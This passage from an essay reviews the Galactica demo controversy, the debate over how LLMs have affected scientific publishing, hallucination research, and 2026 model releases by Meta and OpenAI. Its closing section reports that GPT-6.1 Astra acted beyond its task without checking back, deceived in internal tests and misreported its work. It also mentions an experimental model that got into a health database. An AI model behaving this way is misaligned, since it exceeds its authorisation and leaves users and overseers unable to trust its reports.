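Scialom also defended the citations, saying on the Super Data Science Podcast's *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM* (2023) that people didn't realise how good Galactica was at them. He had trained a version to follow instructions, and when he asked it for a citation for Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, it found the right paper. A title search for "Chinchilla" would have missed that paper, which is called *Training compute-optimal large language models*. One example chosen by someone who built the model shows what the method could do at its best, but is little evidence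 of how often it failed.

Taylor also rejected the criticism that Galactica was "ungrounded", meaning that it handled words with no connection to the things they stand for. He pointed to a test in which the model had to name chemical compounds from a written code for their structure, a task the team had not specifically trained it for. When it wrote "amino", it gave most weight to the part of the code that stood for the amino group. This is a real link between a name and a structure, but the largest model named only 39.2% of 17,052 compounds correctly. Such a link also doesn't let the model check whether a paper exists.

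### RLHF, the chat window and Meta's reputation

On the Super Data Science Podcast, Scialom named two mistakes. Meta had presented the model too much as something that could answer questions and do tasks, though it had not been instruction-tuned, and the web page had overclaimed by saying it could write a paper. He could understand why this bothered scientists. He thought the model would have worked very well after instruction tuning.

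Taylor told Lambert that he didn't think a better model would have helped at all. He doubted that RLHF would have saved the demo, because it came from Meta, which people still associated with the 2016 election. In his view, the breakthrough was always going to come from a company with less "reputational baggage". Andrew Ng had said something similar the week after the withdrawal, but Taylor had seen what happened from inside Meta.

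Scialom and Taylor may both be right, since Scialom was talking about the quality of the answers and Taylor about the reception. ChatGPT had been through RLHF and still made things up, but the public liked it anyway, which supports Taylor's view that accuracy was not what decided how the public responded. But Meta's reputation can't have made a good reception impossible. Developers welcomed Llama 2 only eight months after the Galactica demo, and Taylor himself said that Meta's open releases had since given it a really good name.

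He thought ChatGPT's chat interface explained a big part of its success, more than its abilities did, though he allowed for several causes. The format can't have been enough by itself, because Meta's BlenderBot was a chatbot too. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of the training. Lambert recalled that Galactica failed when someone asked it for a poem about a sad goldfish, but did a great job when they wrote the request as the heading of a document. A base model continues documents, which often start with a heading. Without further training, adding a chat window to Galactica would have encouraged the plain requests it handled badly. Scialom made the same connection on the podcast, saying that a model learns to follow a user's instructions in the training that comes after the base model. So if the chat window made ChatGPT popular, RLHF was part of the reason.

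### Pineau's account

Joelle Pineau, whom the Galactica paper thanks for her leadership support, gave Meta's view to VentureBeat in November 2023. She said Galactica was "absolutely a research project" and never meant to be a product. Meta had done a "low-key release", putting the model on GitHub, and a researcher had tweeted about it. But people got so excited that they expected a product they could use to write their papers. She said the gap between these expectations and the state of the research was too big, that Meta had probably misjudged the expectations, and that today it would "manage the release".

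The launch may well have been low-key by Meta's standards, since the company didn't put Galactica in front of Facebook's users, but Pineau's description leaves out the public demo. MIT Technology Review, quoted in Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*, reported that Meta "had encouraged everyone to try out" the demo. Any users who expected help with writing papers got the idea from Meta, since the website offered to write literature reviews and LeCun's launch tweet promised whole papers with references.

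Using Galactica to help write papers was not a foolish idea. The agreement with Overleaf was for a tool that would do this, and Taylor and colleagues report that Galactica suggested missing citations and topics for their own paper and helped write its abstract and conclusion. Pineau may have meant only that nobody should let the model write a paper unaided, which is reasonable. But the promotion had blurred the difference between helping with a paper and writing one.

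She also told VentureBeat that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because Meta had fine-tuned it on scientific literature, though Meta had actually trained it on that literature from the start. The paper's results support her in part. The largest Galactica model completed 43.1% of a set of chemical reactions correctly, compared with 35.1% for GPT-3, and assigned 29.4% of minerals to the right group, compared with 18.3%. On a set of biomedical facts, however, it scored 8.0%, slightly below GPT-3 at 8.4% and BLOOM, an open general-purpose model, at 9.7%. The team suspected that its way of asking the questions was too hard for all the models. Galactica still got most of the reactions and minerals wrong, and someone who asked it for a reaction would have had no way of telling which answers to trust.

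TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods, is closer to what Pineau was talking about. Galactica did better on it than OPT and BLOOM, but the paper gives no score for GPT-3. The team used a multiple-choice version, in which a model picks an answer instead of writing one. Galactica's low score, despite its carefully chosen training text, is also hard to reconcile with Pineau's explanation.

The paper's tests for offensive text had a similar weakness. The team had the models continue each of 5,000 opening phrases 25 times, for only 20 tokens at a time. Galactica produced much less toxic text than the other models. In the demo, people asked for whole articles, sometimes on hateful premises, and some of the results were antisemitic. A test of 20-token continuations could not have revealed this, and none of the paper's tests measured how often Galactica made things up when it wrote at length.

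## 2024–2026: whether the critics' warnings came true, and how models are released now

In August 2024, LeCun argued on X that Galactica's critics had turned out to be wrong. He wrote that "the scientific publication system was not hurt by the availability of LLMs" (large language models), and that if anything the models had helped. He blamed Black, Marcus and the software engineer Grady Booch for killing Galactica. Black replied that LeCun had killed it himself by overselling it. Amit Raja Naik reported the exchange in an Analytics India Magazine newsletter.

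### Who killed Galactica

Black based his case on LeCun's launch tweet, which had promised whole papers with relevant references. When he tested that promise, Galactica made up references that looked real. He expected LeCun to reply that it was only a demo, and asked whether the public really sees the difference when a demo "comes from Meta, has a slick website, and is heavily hyped". LeCun replied that a scientist's negative reaction had led to the shutdown, so "in simple terms, *YOU* killed it".

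The label "AI doomers", which Naik gives the three critics, doesn't suit Black. He said he used language models in his own research, and he wanted more research on them, along with safeguards for public trust in science. He also approved of Meta's decision to leave Galactica's weights online, because it turned the model from a Meta product into a research prototype. Booch had harshly criticized the model's quality, calling it "little more than statistical nonsense at scale", but that remark doesn't predict catastrophe.

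LeCun had hinted at the same accusation in 2022. Andrew Gelman noted in a blog post the week after the withdrawal that LeCun had approvingly linked to someone who told Marcus that Galactica had perhaps gone offline because "people like you" abused it. In the comments on that post, however, LeCun attributed the decision to the Galactica team itself. This makes the critics' part less direct, since they could upset the team but couldn't switch off the demo themselves.

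Pineau and Taylor came closer to Black's view of what had gone wrong. Pineau blamed misjudged expectations, and Taylor, in the comment that Willison preserved, blamed the lack of checks. But Taylor also thought the criticism was overblown, which supports LeCun. LeCun was probably right that the criticism triggered the withdrawal, but Black had the better explanation, since the promotion and the lack of checks seem to be why there was so much to criticise.

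### The effect on scientific publishing

LeCun's claim about publishing is easier to test than claims about who was to blame. The critics had warned that generated text would enter scientific papers, that it would bring invented references, and that a flood of worthless papers would follow. These warnings have not proved equally accurate.

Generated text did enter the literature. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) searched more than 15 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024 for words that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT's launch, such as "delves". They compared the share of abstracts containing at least one word from a group of such words with the share predicted by the earlier trend. The difference estimates the share of abstracts that contain the words only because a language model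 helped write them. Kobak and colleagues concluded that authors had used a model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. The true share must be higher, since a model can also write an abstract without any of these words.

This confirms Black's prediction that generated text would slip into real submissions, but it isn't evidence of harm, because the method can't distinguish a researcher who asked a model to correct the grammar from one who let it invent the findings. Many of these researchers were presumably using a model to polish their own writing, which ICML had explicitly allowed in 2023.

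Invented references are a clearer harm, and they have got past peer review. In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting generated text, reported that it had checked 4,841 papers from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. It found at least 100 invented citations in about fifty papers, or roughly 1% of the total. GPTZero has an interest in finding such errors, but anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists, so its results are easier to verify than a claim that a model wrote a particular paragraph.

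Black was right that invented references would reach the literature, but they were rare at this conference. If the papers had about forty references each, around one in two thousand was invented. An invented citation doesn't mean that the paper's results are wrong.

The strongest evidence against LeCun is the rise in arXiv submissions. Researchers submitted about 16,000 papers in May 2022, the month that Taylor and colleagues used to illustrate information overload. By September 2026 the monthly figure had reached 40,363, according to arXiv's announcement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. In the announcement, it described the cap as a stopgap in response to AI and said moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time, according to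 *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

Language models do not account for all of this growth, and thin papers are not necessarily fake. But submissions had roughly doubled in the two years before the cap, so most of the increase came after LeCun declared in August 2024 that publishing was unhurt, and his claim is much harder to defend now than it was then. The people who run arXiv evidently think AI has damaged their ability to handle submissions, and honest researchers with three papers ready in one month now have to wait.

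*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence for both sides. It covers preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly the social sciences). Authors who began using language models later posted about a third more papers on arXiv than comparable authors who didn't, and over 50% more on the other two servers. Some of this difference may be because ambitious researchers adopt new tools sooner. The gains were largest for researchers who were probably not native English speakers. This is a benefit, because good scientists have long lost time to working in a language they don't speak well.

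The same study found that more complex language went with a better chance of later publication in papers written without a model, but a worse chance in papers written with one. Editors and reviewers can therefore no longer use polished prose as a rough sign of careful work. Black had made a similar complaint about Galactica's answers.

### The benefits, and whether the demo mattered

LeCun also said that language models had helped science, and many scientists agree. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. These figures are self-reported, and two of the three organisations behind the survey sell or develop AI. Still, the benefit would be considerable even if the scientists had overestimated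 it by half.

Saving time does not necessarily produce better science. About 41% of the scientists said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking. The growing queue at arXiv fits this conclusion, since the models make papers easier to write but people still have to check whether they are good.

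So LeCun was right about the benefits and too confident about the harm. This does not show that Meta should have kept Galactica online, because withdrawing it can hardly have affected the benefits or the harm. ChatGPT appeared thirteen days later, soon had far more users than Galactica ever did, and could help people write both fake papers and honest ones. The Decoder had predicted before ChatGPT appeared that people would use other models in Galactica's place. Galactica's weights also stayed available.

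This complicates both men's arguments. If language models have helped science as much as LeCun says, they did so without the Galactica demo, so its critics did science little harm. Withdrawing the demo in November 2022 also did not prevent the damage Black feared, if that damage has occurred. The withdrawal probably affected Meta most, which lost the user questions the team had hoped to collect and never released its writing assistant for Overleaf.

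### Why models still invent references

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two causes of hallucination. The first is in the base training. Some facts, such as a person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model that has seen one only once or never can't work it out from the rest of its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a base model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The second cause is how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores better than one that admits it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 90%, a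 wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is right with probability p can then expect p − 9(1 − p) points from answering, so answering scores better than "I don't know" only if p is more than 90%.

The title of a rarely cited paper is an arbitrary fact, like a birthday, which may be why models invent references most often on obscure subjects. Linardon and colleagues (2025) saw this pattern when they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write six literature reviews about mental disorders. Of its 176 citations, 35 (19.9%) were to works that don't exist. The rate was 6% for major depression, which is heavily studied, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. GPT-4o is now an old model, and six reviews are a small sample. Newer systems can often search for a paper before citing it, much as Taylor and colleagues recommended in 2022, and this should help a great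 deal when they do.

### Meta from Llama to Muse

Meta left Galactica's weights online during the scandal over that model and continued to publish the weights of its Llama models after Llama 2, but it changed course in 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* announced the first of a new family of models on 8 April. Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* noted that Muse Spark was closed, a departure from the company's earlier strategy. Meta planned to offer selected partners a private preview.

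The change soon became less clear-cut. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported that on 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models small enough to run on a laptop, together with a 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg. He argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that the US needed open models to compete with Chinese ones from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Meta also said it planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2.

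Meta made no such promise about its newest models. When Muse Spark 1.3 came out in September, the company would not say whether it would publish the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 12 October, Meta released its next flagship, Muse Wonder, through its programming interface and its coding tool, Muse Code (Meta, 2026, *Muse Wonder*). Meta again did not say what it would do with the weights, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*. She described Meta as dividing its models by size, opening one with 30 billion parameters and keeping the flagship closed.

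Three days later, size no longer determined which models Meta released openly. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced that a model with 816 billion parameters, nearly seven times as many as the largest Galactica, was free to download. It uses only 42 billion of them for any one token and can run on two powerful desktop computers. This appears to be the version of Muse Spark that Meta had promised in August. Meta now seems to release older large models openly while offering the newest one only through its own services, at least for a time.

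The release was also more careful than Galactica's. Meta gave the open version additional safety training because open weights "carry their own considerations", and tested it for the most severe risks under a written framework. It reported that the model met the framework's thresholds for release, but Meta had set those thresholds itself. It published a model card with detailed results, but released the weights before the full evaluation report. Safety training also protects an open model less than a closed one, because anyone with the weights can train the model further to try to remove it.

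European law gives Meta another factor to consider in deciding whether to release model weights. Constantin explains that Article 53 of the EU's AI Act exempts genuinely free and open models from some of the documentation developers must otherwise give the regulator. However, she notes in her September article that the exemption does not cover frontier models, so it gives developers little incentive to open their most capable ones. The 2022 argument over Galactica's release was almost entirely between Meta and its critics, and neither side had a comparable rule to cite.

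### OpenAI and the Astra models

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 depended on what its models could do and whether they stayed within their instructions. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its coming model. OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September it had concluded that the model reached the critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a suitably equipped model at this level can find new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction.

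OpenAI still released the model, GPT-6 Astra, two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed and said that protections against harmful cyber actions had been significantly strengthened. OpenAI responded to the dangerous capability by delaying the release and adding safeguards, but it did not withhold the model.

OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, for a different reason. On 28 September, it confirmed that it had dropped the launch planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved in some ways, including on "model laziness", but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News,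 also cites The Wall Street Journal's finding that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the model would go beyond its original task without checking back for further directions.

This decision was much more cautious than Meta's in November 2022, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public could try the model. But OpenAI confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, and the company was already under scrutiny because one of its experimental models had got into an Australian health database. Outsiders also can't check how bad GPT-6.1 Astra was, as anyone with a web browser could with Galactica.

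In 2022, people argued about invented references, false articles and offensive language. Such text does harm mainly when somebody believes it or passes it on, and Meta could stop its own demo from producing more by closing a web page. An agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, can do damage without persuading anyone, and switching it off does not undo a break-in. This explains why hacking and unauthorised actions weighed heavily in OpenAI's decisions about Astra, and why OpenAI did not cite ordinary hallucination, which had been enough to end Galactica's demo.

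The problem of false output has not entirely gone away, however. Users of GPT-6.1 Astra would sometimes have received a false report of what the model had just done for them. Like the scientists who asked Galactica for references, they would have had to check the work themselves to find the error.
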